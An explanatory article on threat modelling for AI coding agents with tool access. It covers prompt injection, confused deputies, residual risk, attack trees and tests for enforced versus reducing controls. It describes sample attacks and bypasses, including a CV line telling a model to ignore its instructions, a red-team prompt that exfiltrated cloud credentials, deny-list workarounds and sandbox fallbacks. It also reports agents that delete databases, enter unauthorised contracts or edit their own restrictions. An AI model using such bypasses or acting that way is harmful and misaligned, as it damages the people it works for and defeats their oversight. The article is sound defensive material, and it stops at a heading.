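# Threat modelling for AI agents with tool access: protected, unprotected and residual risks

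## Agents, threat models and the classes of risk

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and ordinary software to carry them out. When a test fails, an agent opens the files, edits the code, reruns the test and commits the result, whereas a chatbot would explain what might be wrong. This ability to act through software is called tool access. It lets the agent run commands, edit files, call online services and use credentials such as passwords and access tokens.

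Companies now grant agents a great deal of access. In its 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Its developers now routinely work with that level of access. Anthropic splits the resulting risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but each new permission has increased the potential damage. The engineering problem has become how to cap the blast radius, which is the harm an agent can still cause once its controls are in force.

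A threat model is the usual tool for that problem. It lists what could go wrong with a system and records what its operators have done about each possible failure.

### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. The harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment, turns some of that text into actions.

The loop starts when the harness sends the model a prompt. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the prompt contains the user's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls` to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and produces a message for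 the user. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls, according to the company's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

GitHub, documenting the same loop in its Copilot command-line tool, calls the harness's part "purely mechanical". The harness executes the model's tool calls, and nothing in the basic loop checks whether they are a good idea. A user can ignore a chatbot's suggestion to run a command that would delete the wrong folder, but when an agent produces the same command, the harness runs it before anyone has read it. Google's *Focus on Agents* gives a more ordinary example, in which an agent emails the wrong "Mike" and so gives private data to a stranger. To check such actions, people have to add something to the loop, such as an approval prompt, a blocked folder or a weaker credential.

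The loop also puts tool output into the same prompt as the user's request, so a web page the agent fetches at one step can influence the command it issues at the next.

### The four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which fifteen practitioners wrote together, defines the practice as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. In most current versions the analysis follows four questions:

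1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

The wording of the four questions took years to settle. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains that people often change the first question to "What are we building?", which tempts a team to analyse the whole system, including finished parts, instead of the part it is working on, which is still easier to change. The manifesto's version of the last question is softer and refers to "a good enough job". The third question covers mitigating a risk, eliminating it, transferring it to someone else or accepting it, and Shostack counts knowing what the team will not do, and why, among the useful results.

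OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit that publishes software security advice, applies the same four questions to agents. A small open-source project, claude-sandbox, shows how they can be answered. It restricts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when a developer runs it inside a development container (an isolated workspace on the developer's machine). In claude-sandbox's *Threat model*, the adversary is an attack contained in text the developer did not write. The attack might be aimed at stealing credentials, taking over the developer's editor, gaining extra privileges inside the container or reaching other machines on the internal network. One table matches each blocked attack path to the mechanism that blocks it. A second table, in *Deliberately exposed and out of scope*, lists what stays open, why, and what the user should do about it.

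The project at first left the internal network out of scope. By June 2026 it was blocking access to that network by default, partly because some of its users work beside laboratory motion controllers, where a hostile session could cause a physical accident.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Some failures are plain errors with no attacker involved. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* lists a failure mode in which the user asks a session to set up GitHub access and it reads a file of stored passwords "to save you a step".

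Other failures start with prompt injection, in which a third party plants text in what an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's request and the applicant's CV as one run of text, with no boundary between instructions and data, and predicts what comes next.

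The article's title makes a comparison with an older attack on databases, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent that attack completely by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. David C thinks it quite possible that language models will never have an equivalent defence.

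The second idea, the confused deputy, is much older than language models. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells the original story, which he calls nearly true, of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records. The compiler held two authorities, its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which one to use.

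The same thing can happen to an agent with a shell, with the agent in the compiler's place and a web page's author in the user's. Hardy's remedy was to redesign the system so that a single token both names a file and grants permission to write to it. David C argues that a language model can't be repaired this way because it is "inherently confusable", and that it is more sensible to limit what a confused model can do. The worst case to plan for is then whatever an attacker would do with direct access to the agent's tools.

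### Inherent and residual risk

Risk managers distinguish the risk that exists before anyone acts on it from the risk that remains afterwards. NIST's *Inherent Risk*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines the first as the risk an organisation faces when its managers have taken no action aimed specifically at changing the severity of that risk. NIST takes the definition from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations, whose guidance companies and federal agencies use. For a coding agent, this baseline has to be imagined, because the model has already been trained to resist prompt injection to some degree. A workable reading is an agent with all of its user's permissions and no controls.

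NIST's *residual risk* gives three definitions of the term. Two describe the portion of risk that remains after an organisation has applied its security measures or controls, and the third describes the risk that remains after it has documented and performed its responses. ISO 31073, the international vocabulary for risk management, defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment" and has no entry for inherent risk. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces ISO 31073 without changes.

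That definition is broader than it looks because ISO counts "retaining the risk by informed decision" as treatment, along with removing the source of a risk. If a company examines a possible failure and decides to accept the risk, it has treated that risk, and all of it is residual. ISO adds that residual risk can include unidentified risk, and that controls do not always have the effect people assume.

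### Protected, reduced and unprotected risks

The useful way to classify an agent's failures is by how two kinds of control affect them. An enforced control is a mechanism outside the model that blocks a stated action on every listed path while its stated assumptions hold. A reducing control makes a failure rarer or less harmful, but it can err, and persuasive enough text may get past it. Model training and human approval of each command are both reducing controls.

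A protected risk is a failure that an enforced control blocks. A reduced risk is one that only reducing controls address. An unprotected risk is one that no control addresses, because someone chose to leave it, it fell outside the scope of the work, or nobody thought of it.

In the formal sense, residual risk includes all reduced risks, all unprotected risks, and the chance that an enforced control rests on a false assumption. Security writers often use the term more narrowly. David C tells risk owners that prompt injection "will remain a residual risk", meaning one they can reduce but not remove, which covers only the reduced class. *Residual Risk*, from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, uses the term in the wide sense, for whatever remains after both mitigation and enforcement.

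The difference matters when managers decide which risks to accept. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) describes risk tolerance as readiness to bear the risk that remains. A manager who approves a list of reduced risks, believing it complete, also bears every unprotected risk that the list leaves out. From here on, "residual" has its wide, formal meaning.

### The example agent

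An example makes the classes of risk easier to follow. An engineer at a software company runs a coding agent on a laptop and uses it all day for bug fixes, tests and small deployments.

| Part | What the example agent has |
|---|---|
| Tools | A shell, file reading and writing, web fetch |
| Credentials | A token for the company's code repository; a cloud role for the staging environment, where the company tests changes before release |
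| Outside text it reads | Web pages, documentation in other people's code, issues, pull requests and their comments, output from commands |
| Assets around it | Source code, SSH keys (which log the engineer in to other machines), the production database, customer data, backups |

The shell matters most because, without a sandbox, it runs with the engineer's own permissions. The agent can then reach anything the engineer could reach from the command line, which may be a lot on a working laptop. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists places where credentials are commonly stored in plain files, including `.env` files inside projects, `~/.aws/credentials` for Amazon's cloud and `~/.kube/config` for server clusters. Nobody has issued the example agent a production credential, but it could get the same access from one left in a configuration file.

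Agents read outside text during normal work. Microsoft (2026) describes build servers where a coding agent may read the title, description and comments of a pull request on a machine that also holds repository tokens and cloud credentials. Anyone who can comment on the pull request can write text that the agent may read.

### Three failures, sorted

Suppose a web page contains planted text telling the agent to read the engineer's private SSH key and send it to an outside server. The engineer runs the agent in a sandbox, which is a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces, and has configured it to stop the agent and any program it starts from opening the folder with the keys. Even if the model follows the planted instructions, the agent can't read the key, so this risk is protected. Anthropic makes the same claim about Claude Code's sandbox, though by default that sandbox lets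 the agent read files and blocks network access instead. The agent in this example needs the web, so blocking the folder is the better choice. The protection holds only if the sandbox is on and covers both the file tool and the shell, and if the project folder contains no copy of the key.

Suppose a comment on an issue persuades the agent to add a back door to the company's code and push it to the repository. The agent has to be able to push, and a malicious push uses the same token as a legitimate one, so a sandbox cannot tell them apart. The model's training reduces the risk, as do the measures claude-sandbox recommends, which are to limit the token to one repository and let it expire within 7 to 30 days. The single-repository limit also completely blocks pushes to the company's other repositories. Because the same control can block one failure and only reduce the risk of another, a failure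 has to be stated precisely before its risk class is meaningful.

In the third failure, the agent installs a software package as a routine step, and the package's code exploits a flaw in the laptop's kernel, the core of the operating system, to break out of the sandbox. claude-sandbox's *A credential-isolation tool, not a general-purpose sandbox* lists kernel exploits among its "documented non-goals, not bugs" and leaves patching to the user. If nobody at the company handles patching or vets packages, this risk is unprotected. Patching the kernel promptly would move it into the reduced class.

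The reduced class covers any amount of reduction, however small. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but it included a step to read `~/.aws/credentials`, encode the contents and post them to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials out 24 times, a 96% success rate for the attacker. The model's defences were based on detecting departures from what the user wanted, and here the user had entered the request. With those defences alone, the risk still counts as reduced. A network rule that blocks the outgoing request, or a file rule that blocks access to the credentials, would make it a protected risk.

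## Mapping what the agent can reach, who can steer it and what could go wrong

Failures have to be listed before they can be sorted into classes. The list is more reliable when it is derived from the deployment itself, because a list written from memory will mostly contain attacks its author has read about. To derive it, the analyst records what the agent can reach and who can influence it, diagrams how data moves between the parts, and works backwards from each serious outcome to the steps that would produce it.

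### Assets and credentials

The inventory begins with the assets that the company would be harmed by losing, leaking or corrupting. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a ten-phase playbook for agent systems, recommends following each asset from creation through storage, transmission and use to deletion, and flagging every point where it enters a less trusted part of the system. This reveals forgotten copies. For example, a company may guard its production database carefully but still have last month's customer records in staging because a developer needed realistic test data.

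Credentials belong in the same inventory, along with what each one gives access to. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, lists keys and tokens among the places to start and suggests working out which services a thief could affect with each one. The example agent has some credentials that the company issued and others that happen to be on the laptop.

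| Item | How the agent comes to have it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Repository token | Issued | Source code, issues and pull requests, possibly in several repositories |
| Staging cloud role | Issued | Staging servers, storage and database, with any customer records copied there |
| SSH keys | In the engineer's home folder | Other machines the engineer logs in to |
| Engineer's own cloud login | Saved by a command-line tool | Whatever the engineer may do in the cloud, perhaps including deleting backups |
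| Production database password | Left in a configuration file | Live customer data, and the power to delete it |

The last three rows would not appear in a description of the agent's setup. To find them, someone has to search the laptop from the account the agent runs under, including its environment variables and the settings of other tools. The search matters because a saved personal login can make a narrowed staging role pointless.

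### Inputs that outsiders can write to

The next inventory lists everything the agent reads and who can write to each item. Some of the example agent's inputs are public. Anyone can publish a web page, and if the repository is public, almost anyone can open an issue. An attacker doesn't have to know which company will read the text. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how attackers tailor content to common queries and place it where an agent's tool will fetch it. For example, a page that appears to explain a common error message would reach many coding agents that search for that error.

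Other inputs look internal but can contain outside text. Staging logs may include whatever people typed into the application's forms, and test output may repeat strings from third-party packages. Many coding agents also load a file of project instructions at the start of each session, so anyone who gets a change to that file merged can instruct the agent in every later session. The engineer's own prompts can also contain outside text, since engineers paste in setup instructions from colleagues and web pages.

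Christian Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, adds tool descriptions as another input. An agent reads these descriptions to decide which tool to use, so the author of a third-party tool can hide instructions in its description. The example agent currently has no third-party tools, but connecting one would add an input as well as a capability.

### Data flows and trust boundaries

A data-flow diagram combines the two inventories. Microsoft's *Threat modeling tool* builds these diagrams from processes, data stores, data flows, external interactors (people or systems outside the design) and trust boundaries. Data or requests cross a trust boundary when they pass between parts of the system that the operator trusts to different degrees.

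In the example, the processes on the laptop are the harness, the shell and any programs the shell starts. The model runs on its provider's servers. The data stores are the laptop's disk, the code repository, the two databases and the backups. The external interactors are the engineer and all the outsiders who write text. Trust boundaries separate the laptop from the web, the model provider, the repository host and the cloud account, and another separates staging from production.

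The drawing shows flows that are easy to miss in the inventories. Two lead to the disk, one through the harness's file tool and one through the shell, so a rule that stops the file tool from opening a folder doesn't stop a shell command from printing the same files. Another flow runs from the laptop to the model provider, because the harness puts the contents of files the agent reads into the prompt. That could count as a leak, depending on the company's contract with the provider, but the contract in this example allows it.

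The MAESTRO playbook recommends checking each boundary crossing for authentication, authorisation, input validation, output encoding, encryption, rate limits and logging. When the example agent pushes code, the repository host can authenticate the token and confirm that it permits the push, but it can't determine who prompted the change. The playbook therefore treats the confused deputy as a trust-boundary problem.

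### Accidents and attacks

The playbook sorts threat actors into external attackers, malicious insiders, compromised agents, nation states and automated threats such as botnets. All five involve hostile intent, but an agent can do the same damage without any.

In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes a coding agent on the Replit platform that invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database. OpenAI's guide gives a less dramatic, hypothetical case in which an invoice-processing agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to enter a contract.

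The example agent could just as easily cause a disaster by mistake. Suppose the engineer asks it to delete old test data. It finds the production database password in a configuration file, mistakes that database for a test copy and deletes the records. Every permission check passes, and a filter for planted instructions doesn't help because there are none.

This agent therefore has at least four sources of risk: outsiders who plant text, suppliers of hostile packages, people inside the company who misuse or misdirect the agent, and honest mistakes by the agent or the engineer. Screening web pages may help against the first, but only a limit on deletion itself covers all four.

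### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

OpenAI's guide proposes three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with controls in force, which matches Anthropic's use of "blast radius". The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision. The guide gives no units or formula for any of these measures, so they can describe a deployment in a structured way but can't be added up into a score.

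The example agent's reachable surface includes every file the engineer's account can open, every web server the laptop can contact, the repository, the staging environment and, through the stray password, the production database. Without enforced controls, the effective blast radius is all the harm possible across that surface. Blocking access to the SSH folder reduces it by preventing theft of the keys stored there. Training the model to resist planted text leaves the blast radius unchanged, because all the same harms remain possible.

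The most an agent can do on its own depends on which of its actions need a separate decision before they take effect. OpenAI describes a coding agent that can open a draft pull request but can't merge it. If content in the repository leads that agent to disable a security test, the worst it can produce on its own is a bad proposal and some wasted time. The same limit would apply to the example agent's repository access if the company required a second engineer to approve every merge.

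The staging role has no such checkpoint, so the agent could delete the staging database in one command. With the stray password from the forgotten file, it could delete the production database just as quickly, which is the most damage it could do in the whole deployment. Removing the password would lower that maximum more than a stricter merge rule would.

Teams can easily calculate this measure for one route and forget the others. OpenAI gives the example of a support agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies for a person to approve. The approval step limits what the agent can send as a reply, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may have another permitted way to disclose them.

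### Tracing an outcome backwards

Attack trees help a team find those other routes. Bruce Schneier popularised the method in *Attack Trees* (1999). It puts the attacker's goal at the root of a tree and the ways of achieving it in the branches. Shostack recommends the trees in a book chapter also called *Attack Trees* (2014), both for finding threats and for organising threats found by other means.

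*What Are Attack Trees?*, published by Amenaza, a company that sells software for drawing them, describes two ways the branches join. An AND node requires everything directly beneath it to happen, while an OR node requires only one item. Schneider's tree for the theft of a developer's credentials has an AND node at the top, so the attack works only if the developer installs a malicious tool server, its instructions reach the agent, the server has access to stored credentials, and the agent can contact the attacker. The second condition is an OR node, because the instructions could be in the tool's description from the start or arrive when someone alters a legitimate tool after approval.

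Despite the name, nothing in this structure requires an attacker. *Foundations of Attack Trees* traces the method back to work on fault trees, which engineers use to analyse how equipment fails. A tree for the example agent can therefore include mistakes:

- Customer data leaves the company. All three of these must happen (AND):
  - The agent, or a program it started, reads customer data. One source is enough (OR):
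    - records copied into the staging database
    - the production database, opened with the stray password
    - an export or log file on the laptop
  - Something starts the disclosure. One cause is enough (OR):
    - planted text in a web page, issue or comment
    - hostile code in a package the agent installed
    - a prompt that someone else wrote and the engineer pasted in
    - the agent's own mistake
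  - The data gets out. One channel is enough (OR):
    - a request to an outside web server
    - a push or comment that outsiders can read
    - a storage folder in the staging account, opened to the public

With three sources, four causes and three channels, the tree contains 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 routes. A perfect defence against planted text would close nine of them, and blocking all requests to outside web servers would close 12. Removing customer data from all three sources would close every route, because an AND node fails if any one of its branches fails. The routes are not equally likely, so these counts don't measure probability, but they show whether a control closes every route.

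A popular shortcut, which Schneider recommends, is to check each session for what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta, meaning access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If all three are present, one should be removed. Removing the data or the outward channels cuts off a whole branch of the tree above, but removing untrusted content still leaves the nine routes that result from the agent's mistakes.

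A tree for the loss of the production database is shorter, and none of its steps requires an outsider. The agent must be able to read the password, the database account behind the password must have permission to delete, and the agent must run a deletion against that database. The loss is permanent only if the backups also fail or disappear.

### What the catalogues add and omit

Public catalogues of threats help a team find branches it has missed. The oldest in common use is STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* applies these categories to each element of a data-flow diagram. Teams might overlook repudiation here, which means denying responsibility for an action. If the example agent's token belongs to the engineer's account, the repository may record the agent's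 pushes under the engineer's name, and an investigator may be unable to tell which of them made a given push.

Lists made for agents add more threats to consider. OWASP lists 17 agentic threats, including memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts information that an agent stores and later relies on. For the example agent, an attacker could plant text that gets copied into the project's instruction file and steers every later session. The list also includes resource overload, which could happen if the agent got stuck in a loop and kept creating cloud servers. OWASP (2025) developed a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, with more than 100 contributors. Some of its entries, such as insecure communication between agents, don't apply to a single agent on a laptop.

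MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the foundation model to the surrounding ecosystem of users, services and other agents. The playbook's checklist for the monitoring layer includes log manipulation, so a team would check whether the example agent can edit its own logs. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), from a US non-profit research organisation, groups attack techniques under 16 tactics, such as credential access and exfiltration. It also labels techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realised, which can help a team decide what to examine first. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that one project with industry partners helped produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. They also report that ATLAS now has monthly releases, which means a copy from a year ago is out of date.

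Coverage of accidents is patchy. Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) describes STRIDE as taking an attacker's viewpoint and defines tampering as an unauthorised ability to change something. That definition is a poor fit for an agent's deletion of the wrong records using a valid password. Every ATLAS tactic describes something "the adversary" is trying to do. MITRE's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers an adversary who uses an agent's tool to destroy data, so it does not cover the same deletion after a routine request.

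OWASP's longer list likewise defines tool misuse as caused by attackers. It lists misaligned behaviour without malicious input as a separate threat, but distinguishes this from random error. The Top 10 is broader, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes ambiguous prompts and excessive privilege among the causes of tool misuse. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the Top 10, classifies the Replit deletion under "Rogue Agents", alongside compromised agents that collude or copy themselves. A team worried about ordinary mistakes might not look in that category.

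No threat catalogue can identify the attack paths in a particular deployment. A catalogue has the same "prompt injection" entry for an agent with no credentials as for one with a production password in a nearby folder. Schneider argues that checking components one at a time can also miss attacks that run through several of them. His example is an email assistant whose mailbox, document search, model and tools each pass a STRIDE review. An attack like EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot that needed no click from the victim, could still send a message through all four and extract data, even though each part works as designed. He says applying STRIDE to the whole path reveals the problem.

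OpenAI's guide recommends starting with separate components because they are easier to model than a whole system. It also recommends testing capabilities in combination, since a shell with unrestricted egress (network traffic leaving the agent's environment) can bypass controls elsewhere. A team can do both by using the catalogues to look for missing entries and the trees to establish which paths exist.

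### The example agent's failures

For the example agent, this work produces 14 failures. "Either" means that an attack or an accident could cause the outcome.

| No. | Failure | Source | Steps that must all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outsider obtains the engineer's SSH key | Attack | Planted text steers the agent; the agent can read the key; a channel leads out |
| 2 | An outsider obtains the repository token or a cloud credential | Attack | Planted text, a pasted prompt or package code starts the theft; the credential is readable; a channel leads out |
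| 3 | Customer data leaves the company | Either | Something reads the data; something starts the disclosure; a channel leads out |
| 4 | A back door enters the company's code | Attack | Outside text steers the agent; the token permits the push; nobody catches the change |
| 5 | The agent damages another company repository | Either | The token covers that repository; the agent pushes or deletes there |
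| 6 | The agent deletes the production database | Either | A production credential is within reach; it permits deletion; the agent runs the command. Permanent loss also requires the backups to fail |
| 7 | The agent deletes or breaks staging | Either | The cloud role permits the change; the agent runs the command |
| 8 | The agent destroys work on the laptop | Either | The files are writable; the agent deletes or overwrites them; no other copy exists |
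| 9 | A package escapes the sandbox | Attack | The agent installs the package; the kernel has a flaw; the exploit works |
| 10 | The agent interferes with another machine on the internal network | Either | The laptop can contact the machine; the machine accepts the agent's request |
| 11 | Planted instructions carry over into later sessions | Attack | The agent saves them in a file it loads again; nobody removes them |
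| 12 | The agent weakens its own restrictions or alters its logs | Either | The settings or logs are writable; the agent changes them; the change takes effect |
| 13 | The agent runs up a large cloud bill | Either | The role can create paid resources; the agent keeps creating them; no limit stops it |
| 14 | Nobody can tell the agent's actions from the engineer's | Either | Both act under one identity; no separate record distinguishes them |

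## How to tell a control that enforces from one that reduces

We have to sort the controls before we can sort the 14 failures. A test from 1970s work on shared computers is a better guide than the controls' names, because people use words such as "policy" and "guardrail" for both kinds.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out how the US Air Force could safely let people with different security clearances use the same computer at the same time. The main danger was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run any program. Existing operating systems offered little defence because their designers had assumed violations would be accidental and built controls for those.

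An agent that planted text has steered poses a similar problem, since its access is legitimate and its shell can run almost any command.

Anderson's solution was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. It has three requirements:

- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
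- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that a program can alter proves nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Honeywell's GCOS III operating system failed all three requirements. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that memory check suspended. The operating system as a whole couldn't serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into it several times.

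Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder named the first requirement complete mediation, a term still used today. It requires a system to check every access to every object, including during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They distrusted reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permissions may have changed since.

They also recommended fail-safe defaults, which means refusing access unless a rule explicitly permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because an error in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and someone soon complains, whereas an error in a list of prohibitions lets something through, possibly unnoticed.

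Unlike least privilege, complete mediation never became common practice (Smith, 2012, *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*). Agent researchers have now returned to complete mediation. According to *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents that plan machine maintenance, the dominant research defence puts a fixed policy outside the model.

*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes one such monitor and evaluates it against the 1972 requirements. The monitor is the only route between the agent and its tool server, it runs in a separate process, and each of its four layers of rules is predictable enough to test on its own. The paper claims complete mediation only for that deployment. If the same agent also had a shell on the laptop, it could bypass the monitor.

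### Four questions

For an agent with tools, these requirements become four questions about any control:

1. Does the control sit outside the model?
2. Does every path to the action pass through it?
3. Can the agent change it?
4. Does it refuse when it breaks?

An enforced control needs a "no" to the question about change and a "yes" to the others.

A control sits outside the model only if it bases its decision on something that text can't influence, such as a file path, a network address or a credential's permissions. A second model that reviews the agent's commands fails this test, even though it is separate software, because carefully written text might manipulate it just as it manipulated the agent.

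Whether a control covers every path depends largely on where it sits. *Kairos* (2026) compares monitors of machine-level input and output with monitors that check tool calls, which cover only the actions an agent declares. If the example agent asks to run `make test`, the harness receives only that command, while the operating system handles every file the tests open and every connection they attempt.

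Paths can also continue after the agent has finished. For example, a sandboxed agent might write a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later runs. Ziv Karliner, head of the security company Pillar, writes in SC Media that his researchers presented seven case studies of escapes from coding tools' sandboxes, in which restricted agents interacted with trusted software outside. He concludes that the boundary must include every system that can act on an agent's output.

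The question about change covers configuration files as well as the control's own code. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to its settings files because, Anthropic explains, a command that could edit them could grant itself more access. People can change controls too, so an agent that can't edit a setting might still persuade an engineer to do it. The University of Vermont, for example, warns its administrators that users can widen the sandbox's file-reading rules, although they can't override an administrator's ban on the built-in file tools.

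A control breaks if it crashes, fails to start, or starts with no rules. In each case, the agent is left unchecked unless the system halts.

None of the questions covers Anderson's size requirement, because most working controls would fail it. The kernel that enforces a laptop's sandbox contains millions of lines of code, and nobody has analysed it completely. Size still affects how much confidence the other answers deserve. *Agenra* (2026) presents a monitor with a core small enough for proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The proofs don't cover the policy, though. The monitor can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote, and if an attacker has altered the company directory, it will correctly apply its rules to the wrong address.

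### The form of a protection claim

The answers to the four questions fit into one sentence: while assumptions A hold, action X cannot happen by paths P. For the example agent's SSH key, assuming that the agent is Claude Code, the parts would be these:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumptions (A) | The sandbox is running and blocks the key folder; a permission rule blocks the same folder for the file tools; no command is exempt from the sandbox; the kernel has no flaw the agent can exploit; no copy of the key exists elsewhere |
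| Action (X) | The agent reads the engineer's private SSH key |
| Paths (P) | Shell commands, the programs they start, and the harness's built-in file tools |

Without the paths, the claim becomes "while these assumptions hold, the agent cannot read the key". This is false because Claude Code can also start helper programs, such as scripts that run automatically after an edit, which run outside the sandbox with the engineer's full access. If one copies the key into the project folder, the agent can read it there. Listing the paths makes that gap visible, so the team can close it or record it as unprotected.

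Without the assumptions, the claim becomes "the agent cannot read the key through the shell or the file tools". That is false whenever the sandbox is off, because the permission rule blocks only the file tools.

The claim needs to specify the action just as carefully. The claim about reading the key wouldn't rule out using it, because a background program called ssh-agent can log in to other machines with a key without revealing it.

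### How Microsoft draws the line

Microsoft has made a similar distinction publicly since 2018. It uses its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, last revised in May 2026, to decide which reported flaws receive a security update. A flaw normally qualifies if it defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough.

A security boundary separates code and data that Microsoft trusts to different degrees. Each boundary is meant to prevent something entirely, such as a process without administrator rights accessing or tampering with the kernel's code and data. Defence-in-depth features make attacks harder but may have limits by design, and by default Microsoft doesn't issue an update when someone bypasses one.

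User Account Control, which asks for consent before a system-wide change, and AppLocker, which is meant to stop unauthorised applications from running, are both in the defence-in-depth group. Windows Defender Application Control has nearly the same purpose as AppLocker, but Microsoft does intend to fix bypasses of it. The difference is that the goal Microsoft states for Application Control excludes bypasses that rely on applications the policy already permits and those that require administrator rights. In the terms used above, these exclusions limit the paths and state an assumption.

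Microsoft also lists components that people often mistake for boundaries. One is the separation between an administrator and the main Windows kernel, because an administrator can switch security features off. The list isn't exhaustive, and a component is not a boundary unless Microsoft names it as one. A similar rule suits a threat model for an agent. A control counts as only reducing risk until someone has written down what it blocks, on which paths and under which assumptions.

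The criteria are a commitment to repair boundaries, but they don't show that the boundaries are free of flaws. They determine whether a bypass counts as a defect or an expected limitation, which a team needs to know before relying on a control.

### Prompts, deny-lists, approvals and missing parts

If the engineer writes "never touch production" in the agent's standing instructions, the rule has an effect only when the model follows it, so it isn't enforced from outside the model. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's harness enforces permission rules, whereas instructions in a prompt or project file influence what Claude attempts but don't change what the harness allows.

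Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* covers guidance led by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They write that "The model is never the control." If a user isn't allowed to see certain records, they want the company's existing permission system to filter out those records before the model receives them. For the example agent, the equivalent is to remove the production password from the laptop.

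Next, suppose the engineer tells the harness to refuse any command that starts with `git push`. This rule is outside the model, but it doesn't cover every path, because the agent can write the same command as `git -C . push`. UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* give a similar example, in which a rule against `rm -rf` doesn't stop a script that deletes the files. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form of the command Claude usually produces and isn't a security boundary around the program.

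The claim would be true if it were narrowed to "the agent cannot run a command that begins with these words", but the company wants to prevent the push, however the agent writes the command. The deny-list is still useful against accidents, because an agent that pushes by mistake will usually write the command in the ordinary way.

In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness holds many commands until the engineer answers, so human approval can enforce the rule that a given command doesn't run without a yes. It can only reduce the risk of a harmful command running, because that depends on the engineer noticing the harm, perhaps late in the day and after the agent has given a plausible reason. Microsoft's classification of User Account Control is consistent with this distinction.

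Even the narrower claim weakens if the engineer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", because Claude Code then saves a rule that lets matching commands run without a prompt in later sessions. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of remembered check.

A sandbox can pass the other questions and still let commands run unprotected when it breaks. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs the bubblewrap package. If the package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands with no sandbox. Bike4Mind's *Sandbox Troubleshooting* describes the same behaviour in another command-line tool, which shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed even though the sandbox is enabled.

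Claude Code's `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit if the sandbox is unavailable. The `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting must also be false, because otherwise Claude can ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. With both settings in place, the sandbox can count as an enforced control for the actions and paths it covers.

The engineer should still check that the sandbox is working. Anthropic recommends asking Claude to run test commands, including one that tries to create a file in the home folder. Typing the command directly into Claude Code isn't a valid test, since commands typed there usually run outside the sandbox.

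### A policy engine with no policy

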